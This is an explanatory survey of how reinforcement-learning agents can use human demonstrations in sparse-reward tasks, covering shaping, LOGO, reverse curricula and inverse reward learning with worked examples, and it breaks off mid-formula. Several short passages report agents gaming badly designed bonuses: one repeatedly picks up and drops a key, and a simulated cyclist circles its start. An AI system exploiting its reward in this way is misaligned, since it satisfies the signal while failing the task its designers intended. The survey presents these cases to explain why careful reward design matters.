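# How to interpret human demonstrations in sparse-reward reinforcement learning

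## Sparse rewards and the ways to read a demonstration

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Programs trained this way play Go and Atari video games and control robot arms. The start of learning is often difficult when the reward arrives only at the end of a long task. A program without prior knowledge can practise for a very long time without receiving any reward, and until it receives some, it has no grounds for preferring one action to another. Researchers call such a reward sparse. A common remedy is to give the program a recording of a person doing the task, known as a demonstration.

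The program may copy the person in the recording, treat the recording as evidence about what earns reward, or use it to infer how the task works, for instance that a door opens only for someone who holds the key. These uses differ most clearly when the person is clumsy or confidently mistaken.

### The learning problem

Sutton and Barto (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning*, set out the vocabulary that most of the field uses. The learner is the agent, and everything it acts upon is the environment. At each time step the agent observes a state, such as the position of the pieces on a board, and chooses an action. The environment then returns a reward, always a single number, together with the next state. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions in each state, and an episode is one complete attempt at the task. The agent's aim is to maximise the return, the sum of the rewards still to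 come, with later ones counting for less:

G = r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives on the tenth step adds about 0.39 to the return.

A reward measures how good a moment is, and a value measures what the moment leads to. The value Q(s, a) is the return an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. An agent with correct values for the best policy would need only to pick the action with the highest Q in each state. Q-learning, one of the simpler algorithms, estimates those values from experience. The agent typically begins with every Q(s, a) near zero. After it takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′, it revises one entry:

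Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the new state, and the learning rate α sets how far the old estimate moves. The bracket contains the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A reward at the end of a task therefore first raises the estimate one step before it, then the estimate two steps before it, and so on back to the start. The agent must also try actions it does not currently favour to find better ones. In the simplest scheme, ε-greedy exploration, it takes a random action with small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise.

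### A corridor with twenty junctions

An agent moves along a corridor with twenty junctions, going left or right at each one. One choice leads to the next junction, and the other leads into a side passage with no reward and no way back. The agent receives a reward of 1 if it makes all twenty choices correctly and 0 otherwise. Theorists call this kind of task a combination lock, and *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) traces it at least to work by Koenig and Simmons.

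An agent that chooses at random at each of the twenty junctions gets through with probability 1/2^20, or one in 1,048,576. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) gives the same figure, about one in a million, for uniform exploration of a twenty-step lock. Each additional junction halves the chance, so with thirty it is about one in a billion.

Q-learning does not improve these odds. Before the first success, every reward and every stored value is zero, so the update changes nothing and the agent chooses at random. *Jump-Start Reinforcement Learning* (Uchendu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) presents a theorem that on some tasks an ε-greedy learner whose values start at zero needs a number of samples exponential in the length of the task. The textbook *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) calls the performance of ε-greedy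 here "disastrous rather than merely suboptimal". With α = 0.1, the first success raises the value of the correct action at junction 20 from 0 to 0.1 and leaves the values at the other nineteen junctions at zero. Unless the agent stores and replays old experience, it has to reach junction 20 again before the value at junction 19 can change, and random play gets there once in 524,288 attempts.

The difficulty comes as much from undirected search as from the reward. An agent that recorded which turns ended in side passages, and repeated the turns it had identified as correct, would fail at most twenty times, because each junction has only two options and a wrong turn reveals the right one. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) describes a similar case, in which such an agent finds the best policy for an N-step task within N episodes. Keeping this record is easy when the junctions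 are numbered but much harder when each state is a camera image, because, as Uchendu and colleagues note, the efficient exploration methods need estimates of uncertainty that are difficult to obtain from neural networks. A demonstration is one of several ways to get an agent through the corridor, and in practice it is often the one that takes the least effort.

Suppose the agent has one correct demonstration and takes the demonstrated action 90% of the time at each of the 20 junctions. Its chance of reaching the reward is 0.9 to the power of 20, or about one in eight. That chance falls quickly if the agent follows the demonstration less often. At 80% it is one in 87, and at 60% it is about one in 27,000, which is still 38 times better than random play.

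Practical tasks can have the same shape. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, a player needs several hundred well-chosen actions to leave the first room alive, and the deep Q-learning system that first mastered many Atari games did not learn to do it, as Torrey (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning via Reasoning from Demonstration*, points out. The difficulty has outlasted that generation of algorithms. Khan, Dixit and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindfolded Controller*, ran PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, on a simulated moon landing, and it did not solve the task in a million steps. When they started PPO from a policy that imitated a single successful landing, it needed 216,000 steps to reach a score it had otherwise missed in the full million. (The landing came from a pretrained model that had received a description of the task in words, so the demonstrator in this case was not human.)

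### Two meanings of bias

Writers on demonstrations use the word "bias" in two senses and often confuse them. In one sense, a bias is a helpful preference that a designer deliberately builds into the learner's choices, such as the 90% copying rule. Schaal, in *Learning From Demonstration*, an early paper on the subject, also treated bias as helpful, observing that people take "initial biases" from watching others and seldom learn a task from scratch. Liu et al. (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, use "expert-induced bias" for what a human supervisor adds by taking over a robot during training, and they credit it with turning random exploration into structured data collection.

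In the other sense, a bias is a fault in the human's own behaviour, such as a habit, a false belief about the task, or a weakness for quick gains. Demonstrator error consists of this bias and noise, which is the slips that differ from one attempt to the next. Theorists often describe noise with the Boltzmann model, in which serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Recording the same person more times helps to average out the noise but not the bias, which is present in every recording.

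Suppose the person demonstrating the corridor holds a false belief about junction 12 and always turns the wrong way there, but chooses correctly at every other junction. An agent that copies this person's choices 90% of the time gets past junction 12 only when it departs from the example. Its chance of reaching the reward is 0.9 to the power of 19, times 0.1, or about one in 74. That is nine times worse than with a demonstrator who is right at every junction, but still some 14,000 times better than random play. An agent that always copies never succeeds. The best copying rate for this demonstrator is 95%, the share of junctions at which the person is right, and the agent then succeeds about once in 53 attempts. So a strong tilt toward the human's choices can help even when the human is wrong somewhere, provided the agent sometimes departs from them.

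### Three readings of one recording

The debate uses a distinction drawn by Torrey, who holds that most systems view demonstrations primarily as "sources of behavioral bias", meaning that demonstrations tilt the learner toward certain behaviour, whereas people facing sparse-reward tasks seem to treat them more as sources of causal knowledge. This distinction omits a third reading, common in other branches of the field, which treats behaviour as evidence about reward. An example set in a small room is enough to show how these three readings differ.

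DoorKey is a standard test task set in a room with a key in one corner and a locked door, with the goal on the other side of the door. *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* (2026) describes the task as natively sparse, with a reward only for reaching the goal. Suppose a person starts near the door, wanders to the far wall for no good reason, comes back, picks up the key, unlocks the door and walks through.

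On the behavioural reading, the agent uses the recording to bias which actions it chooses or which states it visits, without inferring why the person acted that way. It treats the demonstration as a list of situations paired with actions, such as stepping forward on a particular square or picking up the key when next to it. Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce the recorded actions. Other methods store the recorded steps with the agent's own experience and add a penalty for departing from them. *Learning Agentic Policy from Action Guidance* (2026) describes this as the classical way to start exploration under sparse rewards, and reports that recent work on language models applies a similar idea using expert solutions. The list includes the walk to the far wall along with every other step. It covers only the squares where the person stood,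 so a cloned policy that strays from them has little guidance, and Khan and colleagues explain how its errors can then compound over an episode. Much of the list also becomes useless if someone moves the key to another corner.

On the reward reading, the recording is evidence about which outcomes earn reward, or about how much progress a state represents. The agent might conclude that later states in a successful recording are worth more than earlier ones, so holding the key is better than not holding it, and an open door is better than a closed one. It can then reach those states by its own route. The person's wandering causes a different problem here. The far wall appears later in the recording than the starting square, so reaching it looks like progress even though it wasn't.

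The causal reading uses the recording to learn which events cause which others. From the room, the agent learns that touching the key makes the door openable and that touching the openable door brings success. These two facts divide the task into two subtasks and remain true wherever the key lies. The causal reading leaves out the walk to the far wall because it led to nothing. Torrey asked a colleague who had never played video games to watch the first room of Montezuma's Revenge and describe it. The colleague said that "the cowboy had to go get something and bring it up there", which is too vague to follow as a list of actions but is usable as a plan.

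Torrey therefore claims that a demonstration can be arbitrarily poor and still support the causal reading, as long as it ultimately reveals what causes what. A single recording may not meet that condition. If a lamp happens to come on just as the person lifts the key, the recording doesn't show whether the key or the lamp released the door. A successful recording also doesn't show the causes of failure, such as the rolling skull that kills the player on contact, and Torrey accepts that the agent has to discover these through practice. Some tasks also offer little to understand. In the corridor, the correct turn at each junction is a separate fact, so a causal account would be as long as the list of turns.

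The idea of choosing what to extract from a recording is older than these labels. Schaal considered using demonstrations to prime the policy, the values or a model of the task's dynamics, and tried the options on pole balancing with a robot arm. The policy was hard to recover because people balance a pole partly by internal states that no camera records, and because the robot's vision lagged by about 120 milliseconds. A policy fitted to the person's movements could easily drop the pole. Schaal judged the model of the pole's dynamics the most trustworthy thing to extract. With a model learned from a 30-second demonstration, the robot succeeded in a single trial, against 10 to 20 trials without one. This is good evidence that a recording contains more than its actions. It is weaker evidence for the causal reading of a sparse-reward task, because the learner in Schaal's simulations had a reward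 at every step and a model of how a pole swings is much finer-grained than "the key opens the door".

A method's name is a poor guide to which reading it uses. SQIL, an imitation algorithm, assigns a fixed reward to every demonstrated transition, but it doesn't infer what the person was trying to achieve, so it belongs with the behavioural reading. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* (2026) groups it with methods that use demonstrations as examples of the desired behaviour.

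### What a second reward is for

In much of the literature, reading a demonstration as evidence about the reward needs no defence. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, define standard imitation learning as a setting with no reward function, in which the agent has only recorded states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is then an obvious thing to try. However, behaviour only loosely constrains the reward, since the same behaviour can be optimal under many reward functions. Sutton and Barto give the extreme case of a reward that is equal for all states and actions, which fits any behaviour.

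A sparse-reward task is different because the environment already supplies a true reward. In the key room, the agent does not need to infer that the goal lies beyond the door, since the environment will reward it for getting there. Replacing that true reward with one inferred from a fallible person would make the agent's objective less reliable. The demonstration is mostly useful as a denser signal of progress.

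Rewards given during a task can determine whether an agent learns at all. Sutton and Barto recount a study by Reddy and colleagues, who trained a simulated glider to soar on rising air. When the reward came at the end of each flight and depended on the altitude gained, learning failed for flights of realistic length. Learning worked best with a reward at every step, computed from the vertical speed and acceleration of the wind. The researchers found this reward by trying various candidates, and a demonstration might spare a designer some of that work.

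Yet Sutton and Barto themselves warn against putting this sort of knowledge into the reward. They think the reward should specify what to achieve, and that knowledge of how to achieve it belongs in the initial policy or the initial values. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Similarly, an agent in the key room that gets a bonus of 0.5 for picking up the key might repeatedly pick it up and drop it until the episode ends.

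Reward shaping, the practice of adding extra rewards that guide the agent towards the true one, has an answer to the loop. The dense version of DoorKey in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* keeps the true reward and adds a difference of two terms:

r(dense) = r(sparse) + 0.99 Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The potential Φ is a score attached to each state. Suppose it is 0 without the key and 0.5 with it, and the agent's discount factor is also 0.99. Picking up the key then gives a reward of 0.495. Dropping it on the next step gives −0.5, which is −0.495 after one step of discounting, so the loop adds up to zero. Khan and colleagues note that, more generally, shaping of this form does not change the optimal policy. If the potential is too high at the far wall because the person happened to wander there, it may slow the agent down, but it does not change which behaviour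 is best. A progress reward learned from recordings and added outside this form has no such guarantee.

In practice, the choice is therefore between biasing the agent's actions and giving it a signal of progress, and an engineer can do either with the same recordings. *Task-Space Imitation Guidance for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) directly compares a policy cloned from demonstrations with progress rewards that a separate model learned from demonstrations, using sparse-reward robot tasks. The two approaches can also be combined. In *SLOPE* (2026), a robot-learning method for sparse rewards, a small set of good demonstrations guides early exploration and provides the starting point for the potential.

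## What theory says about each reading

The shaping formula that stops an agent from endlessly picking up and dropping a key also limits the damage a bad demonstration can do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that an extra reward of the form

F(s, s′) = γ Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

leaves the best policy unchanged, even when the potential Φ comes from a clumsy demonstration.

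### Shaping with a poor potential

The reason becomes clear when we add up the shaping rewards over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) in the first bracket cancels the −γΦ(s₁) in the second, and the same happens at each later state before the last. If the episode ends after T steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Designers set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends, which leaves −Φ(s₀). The agent doesn't control where it starts, so the returns of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

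The person in the key room wandered to the far wall before fetching the key. A designer might score the states by their order in that recording, with 0.2 at the start, 0.4 at the far wall, 0.6 with the key, 0.8 with the door open and 0 at the goal. If each leg counts as one step and γ is 0.9, the shaping rewards on the direct route are 0.34, 0.12 and −0.8, which sum to −0.2 after discounting. On the detour by the wall they are 0.16, 0.14, 0.12 and −0.8, which also sum to −0.2 after discounting. The true reward of 1 is worth 0.81 on the direct route and 0.729 on the detour, so the direct route leads by 0.081 with or without shaping.

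Agents given other forms of bonus have fallen into loops in experiments. Klassen (2016), in lecture slides on the theorem, describes how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for riding a simulated bicycle towards a goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse, that any other kind of change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows something more about the task.

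Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, showed that a Q-learning agent that receives the shaping reward makes the same updates as an agent that doesn't receive it but starts with the value of every action in each state s higher by Φ(s). A potential taken from a demonstration is therefore a first guess at the values, which the agent then corrects through experience. Klassen notes that the ideal guess is the true value of each state under the best policy.

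A first guess can still make learning very slow. Wiewiora points out that an agent may need exponential time to find the goal when the starting values are too low, but that in deterministic tasks it needs only polynomial time when they are too high. Suppose that, in the corridor with twenty junctions, a designer gives a potential of 1 to every junction in a successful recording and 0 to everything else. This amounts to starting all the values at those junctions at 1. With a learning rate of 1, the value of a wrong turn drops to 0 once the agent tries it, while the other turn keeps a positive value. An agent that always takes the turn with the highest value therefore makes each mistake at most once, so it fails at most twenty times.

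Now suppose the recording comes from the person who turns the wrong way at junction 12. It ends in the side passage, so only the first twelve junctions have a potential of 1. The correct turn at junction 12 leads to a junction with a value of 0, the same as the side passage. After a few visits, both turns at junction 12 have a value of 0, then both turns at junction 11, and so on back to the start. Unless the agent finds the reward by chance first, it ends up searching at random. The theorem still holds, since the best policy hasn't changed, but the agent may take about a million attempts to find it.

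### Guidance that fades

A designer can also apply the demonstration directly to the policy and withdraw it as the agent improves. Rengarajan, Vaidya and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards Using Guidance from Offline Demonstration*, built an algorithm on this plan and called it LOGO, for Learning Online with Guidance Offline. It measures how far apart two policies are by their KL divergence, which is zero when they choose every action with the same probability and grows as they diverge. Each round has two steps:

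1. Starting from its current policy, the agent looks for a policy with a higher expected return, but moves no further than a distance δ. This is an ordinary step of TRPO, a standard learning algorithm.
2. Among the policies within a distance δₖ of the result, the agent adopts the one closest to the demonstrator.

The allowance δₖ starts large and shrinks. Early on, the agent has seen no reward for the improvement step to use, so it learns mostly from the demonstrator. Later it learns almost entirely from the reward.

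The guarantee rests on an assumption about advantage, which is how much more return an action brings than the learner's own average choice in the same state. Rengarajan and colleagues assume that in the early rounds the demonstrator's actions have an average advantage of at least β in every state, where β is greater than zero. The demonstrator needs to beat the beginner but may be far from optimal. Write J for a policy's expected return, D for the new policy's distance from the demonstrator, and ε and ε′ for the largest advantage (in size) of any action before and after the improvement step. Then

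J(new) − J(old) ≥ β/(1−γ) − ε′√(2D)/(1−γ) − √(2δ) γε/(1−γ)²

The β term is the benefit of good guidance. The D term shrinks as the agent moves closer to the demonstrator, and the δ term is the risk in any TRPO step. Once the learner has caught up with the demonstrator and the assumption fails, the guidance step can add a loss proportional to δₖ, so the algorithm shrinks δₖ.

This bound is weakest where rewards are sparsest. An agent that plays the corridor at random has about a one in a million chance of success, and the correct turn at junction 1 only doubles it. So β is at most about one in a million, and the right-hand side is negative unless δ is extremely small. The assumption must also hold in every state, which rules out the person who errs at junction 12.

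The tests were more encouraging than the bound. Rengarajan and colleagues made the rewards sparse in four simulated movement tasks, for instance by giving the agent no reward until it had moved a set distance forward. The demonstrator in each task was a partly trained program. TRPO alone made little progress, and an imitation algorithm did no better than its demonstrator. An agent that first copied the demonstrator and then ran TRPO without further guidance started well but learned little more. POfD, an earlier method that never withdraws the demonstrator's influence, fell short of the best policy. LOGO came close to an agent trained with dense rewards, and it beat DAPG, another method that mixes copying with practice, on all tasks but one.

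An experiment with a wheeled robot tested systematic error better. The robot had to reach a point within a metre of its position, with a reward of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for hitting an obstacle. The demonstrator had trained in a simulator without the obstacle and nearly always drove into it, but LOGO still learned to avoid the obstacle and reach the point. This is good evidence that an agent can keep the useful part of a demonstration and drop a consistent fault. But this fault was easy to detect because each collision brought an immediate penalty. A wrong turn in the corridor is harder to detect because nearly every attempt there earns no reward.

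### The value of more demonstrations

LOGO's guarantee doesn't say how much practice a demonstration saves. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) gives an answer for a related method. The agent first clones the demonstrator, then practises with a penalty of λ times its KL divergence from the clone. To come within ε of the best possible return in a task with H steps, S states and A actions, it needs a number of practice episodes of the order of

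H⁶S³A² / (N ε²)

where N is the number of recordings and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Ten times as many recordings cut this bound on practice to a tenth. The useful part of the result is that scaling, because the bound itself is very loose. With H and S at 20 and A at 2, the numerator is about two trillion, for a corridor that a careful record-keeper solves in about twenty attempts. The algorithm also explores systematically, by favouring actions whose outcomes are still uncertain, so the theorem compares it with other systematic explorers and not with random play.

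The theorem gives a strong guarantee only if the demonstrator is close to optimal. The guaranteed return for the trained agent falls short of the best return by at least as much as the demonstrator's does. For example, a person who turns correctly 95% of the time at each junction gets through the corridor in 36% of attempts. That is a shortfall of 0.64, so the guarantee still holds if the agent fails just as often.

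More recordings can make the results worse when the demonstrator's error is systematic. In small tasks, the method in *Demonstration-Regularized RL* clones the demonstrator by counting actions. If a person took an action n times in n visits to a state with two actions, the clone takes it with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). After one perfect recording of the corridor, the clone chooses correctly two times in three at each junction and succeeds about once in 3,300 attempts. After eight perfect recordings, it chooses correctly 90% of the time at each junction and succeeds about once in eight attempts. If the eight recordings instead come from the person who errs at junction 12, the clone nearly always repeats the error and guesses at the junctions beyond it. It then succeeds about once in 8,200 attempts, and with 98 such recordings, about once in 28,600. The recommended penalty λ also rises in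 proportion to the number of recordings, so more recordings of the same mistake keep the agent closer to the demonstrator who made it.

### Starting from the end of the recording

The methods so far all start the agent at the entrance to the corridor. A designer who can place the agent in any recorded state can avoid nearly all of the search. Place it at junction 20, where one of two turns earns the reward. If it chooses at random until it succeeds, it needs two attempts on average. The success raises the value of the correct turn at junction 20, and the designer moves the starting point back to junction 19. The agent already knows the last turn, so it again has only one unknown choice, which again takes two attempts on average. Repeating this back to the entrance takes

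2 + 2 + … + 2 = 20 × 2 = 40

attempts on average, where random play from the entrance takes 2²⁰, or about a million. With thirty junctions the figures are 60 and about a billion. Starting from the end turns one long search into many short ones, and the attempts add up where they would otherwise multiply.

Here the agent uses the recording only as a list of places to start and learns every turn from the true reward. *Backplay* (2018), which applies this idea to a single recording, therefore requires behaviour that is reasonably good but need not be optimal. The recording does have to reach the reward. If it comes from the person who errs at junction 12, it ends in a side passage from which nobody can succeed. The best starting point is then junction 12, with nine unknown turns ahead, and random play finds the reward once in 512 attempts. An agent that replays its stored experience can learn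 all nine turns from that one success, and the remaining eleven junctions take about 22 more attempts. So a recording that fails just past the middle still reduces the number of attempts from a million to about 530.

The technique of moving the starting point backwards is older than the use of demonstrations to guide it. *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) finds starting points by taking short random walks outward from the goal, while *Reverse Forward Curriculum Learning for Extreme Sample and Demonstration Efficiency* (2024) builds a separate schedule around each demonstration. *Per-Context Reverse Curricula for Sparse-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets the starting point retreat after failures. All of these methods must be able to reset the task to a chosen state, which is simple in most simulators but often laborious with a real robot.

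### Many rewards for one behaviour

The reward reading is harder because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) worked out the full set of rewards under which an observed policy is optimal. The set is large, so they proposed, as a rule of thumb, choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the widest margin.

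The shaping theorem is part of the reason. Adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward never changes the best behaviour, so nobody can tell from the best behaviour whether someone has added it. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) extends the theorem to the full set of reward changes that preserve the best policies. It also explains why watching someone do several different tasks narrows the candidate rewards.

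In the key room, a person who fetches the key, opens the door and walks to the goal may care about reaching the goal, or may care only that the door is open and be indifferent to where they walk next. An agent can use either explanation to get through the door as long as the room stays the same. If someone leaves the door open overnight, what the agent should do depends on which explanation it uses. Skalse and Abate (2024) proved a general version of this in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. For the usual models of human behaviour, the ambiguity does no harm if the agent uses the inferred reward in the environment where it learned that reward, but they could not guarantee this for a new environment.

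### The Boltzmann model at a fork

Real people also make mistakes, so an agent that infers rewards needs a model of how behaviour departs from the best. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which gives the probability of an action as

P(a | s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the available actions, and β is now the person's reliability, unrelated to the β in LOGO. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the person gets closer to always choosing the best action. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) developed a closely related model for drivers' routes, where the recorded data are noisy and imperfect.

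Suppose a person is walking to one of two goals, A or B, and the agent initially considers them equally likely. At each fork, the left path is worth 1 more than the right if the person wants A, and 1 less if the person wants B. With β = 1, someone who wants A turns left with probability e/(e + 1), or 73%, and someone who wants B does so 27% of the time. After one left turn, the agent is 73% confident in A. Each further left turn multiplies the odds of A by e, about 2.7, so after three left turns in total the odds are 20 to 1, or 95% confidence.

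Suppose instead that the person always turns left out of habit. The agent would still compute 95% confidence from the same three turns, but the correct confidence is 50%, because the person would have turned left on the way to either goal. After ten left turns, the agent would compute 99.995%, although the correct confidence would still be 50%.

### Preferences and irrationality

An agent cannot infer both the habit and the goal from behaviour alone, though doing so would help. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all the person's skill, biases and false beliefs. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, so every reward function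 is compatible with everything the person does.

For the person at the forks, the compatible pairs include these:

- The person wants nothing and has a planner that turns left whatever the reward.
- The person loves left turns and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
- The person hates left turns and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Watching the person for longer does not help, because Armstrong and Mindermann's result holds even when the agent knows exactly what the person would do in every state, including states the person has never been in. They also use a result by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever policy an agent adopts, there is some reward function for which its loss is at least half of the worst possible loss.

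Preferring the simplest explanation of a person's behavior does not rule out the three contrived ones above. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. Given a reasonable programming language, they prove that the contrived explanations are close to the simplest possible. Any explanation that fits must reproduce the person's policy, so its program can hardly be much shorter than one for the policy alone, and each contrived explanation adds only a few lines to that. They conjecture, with supporting examples from psychology, that every sensible explanation is much longer, because it must specify the exact strength of every bias, such as how much more an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate than what they will pay for wine. Simplicity also cannot distinguish an explanation from its reverse, in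 which the person wants the opposite and plans against their own goals.

Their solution is to add what they call normative assumptions about what people want or how they reason, which do not come from watching them. People must already share many of these assumptions, since they often agree about what someone else wants and when that person is being foolish. The Boltzmann model is one such assumption, but it is strong and often false. A weaker one would help the agent at the forks. Suppose its designer allows a 10% chance that the person turns left from habit, whatever the goal. Three left turns then give 79% confidence in A instead of 95%. Ten give only 58%, because someone who wanted A would probably have turned right by mistake at least once, so ten left turns in a row suggest habit. The designer has to choose the 10%, since the agent cannot infer it from the recording.

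Looking at how the person decides can also help. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls a bet at poker with a strong hand. She may want money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and judge from his confident play that he has the better hand. These opposite goals lead to the same call. If Alice were a program, we might learn from its code whether it computes its odds from the cards or from Bob's manner, provided we could trust the variable names.

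The impossibility result matters less for sparse-reward learning than it might seem, because it concerns an agent that can learn only from behaviour, and here the environment also gives the true reward. The agent at the forks can walk to A and, if it receives nothing there, walk to B, so a wrong inference only wastes a trip. A designer who keeps only recordings that end in a reward also has information about their outcome that the theorem does not account for. The result applies in full when an inferred reward replaces the true one, or when the true reward is so rare that the agent could follow a false signal throughout training.

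### Wrong models of the person

If every usable model of a person is somewhat wrong, it matters how much error each one can tolerate. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) compares the standard models on this point. The assumption that people act optimally tolerates no error. The Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds, and a third model, in which people maximise reward while keeping their choices varied, lies between them.

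The forks suggest why the Boltzmann model can work even when its assumed error rate is wrong. Suppose the agent assumes that people take the better turn 73% of the time, but this person does so only 60% of the time. Each better turn multiplies the odds of the right goal by 2.7, and each worse turn divides them by 2.7. Because better turns are more frequent, the agent settles on the right goal after enough forks. It would settle on the wrong goal if the person took the worse turn more than half the time.

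Errors about what the person knows, or how far ahead the person looks, are more serious. Skalse and Abate (2024) found in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification*, they single out errors in the discount factor and in the rules by which actions change the state. For example, a person with a discount factor of 0.98 might choose a nearby goal over one 100 steps further away. That choice is sensible if the distant goal is worth less than about 7.5 times the near one, but an agent that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 will conclude that it is worth less than about 2.7 times as much. The gap grows with distance, so the problem is worst in long tasks with a reward only at the end. Assuming the right discount factor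 may not be enough, because a large body of psychological research suggests that people do not discount at a constant rate.

These are statements about what can go wrong, and Skalse and Abate are mainly concerned with learning what a person truly wants. They accept that the standard is lower for imitation, where an inferred reward only has to help the agent learn. A similar standard applies to an agent that uses the inferred reward as a hint about progress and the environment's reward as its objective.

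### Informative mistakes

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) argued in *Human irrationality* that irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's reward than perfect behaviour, if the agent models the irrationality correctly. At a fork, a perfect walker turns left whether the left path is better by 0.1 or by 10, so the turn shows which path is better but not by how much. A Boltzmann walker with β = 1 turns left 52% of the time in the first case and almost always in the second, so the frequency of its mistakes shows how much better the left path is. Chan and colleagues also proved that in some tasks perfect behaviour carries no information about the reward, while Boltzmann behaviour, observed in full, identifies it exactly.

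To see how common this is, they simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control. Each simulated person acted in 20 small random tasks, and an agent with the correct model tried to identify which of 64 possible rewards the person had. With 30-step recordings, every kind except one based on loss aversion had some setting at which the agent inferred the reward better than from a perfect planner. Many other settings, especially extreme ones, made inference worse, so the results show only that some mistakes are informative.

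In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four of the rewards tested, so the agent learned almost nothing from watching. A driver who planned only three steps ahead overtook by going off the road when the reward heavily favored speed. That difference gave the agent about one bit of information, half of what it needed to identify the reward. The recording is therefore useful for the reward reading, even though it would be a terrible one to copy.

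The benefit disappears if the agent has the wrong model of the person. When Chan and colleagues had an agent assume Boltzmann noise but showed it people with other biases, it sometimes did worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial beliefs. Assuming the right kind of bias was often sufficient, even if the agent got its strength wrong. An agent that assumed one form of short-sightedness still did better than one that assumed Boltzmann noise when the person was short-sighted in a different way.

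That last finding is compatible with Skalse and Abate's result that mild errors can be ruinous, because Skalse and Abate ask how bad the inference can get, while Chan and colleagues report how it went on average in particular simulations. The impossibility result still applies to Chan and colleagues' work, because they give the agent a planner that is right or nearly right, which is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for. They also simulated every person with equations the agent could use itself. Real people mix several biases, and Chan and colleagues accept that some are still undiscovered. Experiments have to test whether an agent can learn a model of human error from data.

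### What each guarantee assumes about the demonstrator

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Result if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Potential-based shaping | None | The best policy is unchanged, but learning may be very slow |
| LOGO | Better than the early learner in every state | A possible loss from guidance, which shrinks as the guidance fades |
| Practice with a penalty for leaving the clone | Close to optimal overall | The guarantee weakens by the demonstrator's full shortfall |
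| Starting from recorded states | Reaches the reward at least once | A longer search from the last useful state |
| Boltzmann inference | Errs at random, and less often when errors are costly | High confidence in what may be the wrong reward |
| Inference with a model of bias | Has a bias of roughly the kind the designer expects | Possibly worse than no inference |

The behavioural methods mostly require a good enough demonstrator, which a designer can often check by counting successes. The reward methods can work with a poor demonstrator, but they depend on knowing why the person makes mistakes, which a success count doesn't show. Torrey's condition for the causal reading, that the recording ultimately reveals what causes what, is more about the recording than the person. The argument for it is informal and gives no bound on how much practice the agent would save.

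## Experiments that use demonstrations to steer the agent's behaviour

The theorems about behavioural methods do not establish how much practice a recording saves when the learner is a neural network and the demonstrator is a person. Experimenters have tried several methods, which differ in how strongly they encourage the agent to copy the recorded actions. Similarity shaping and cloning losses push the agent towards those actions. Replay only adds the recordings to the agent's training data, and methods that take starting points or goals from a recording can ignore its actions.

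### Shaping by similarity

Brys, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2015), in *Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration through Shaping*, turned recordings into a shaping potential. An action has a high potential in a state if the demonstrator took the same action in a similar state:

Φ(s, a) = max exp(−|s − s_d|² / 2σ)

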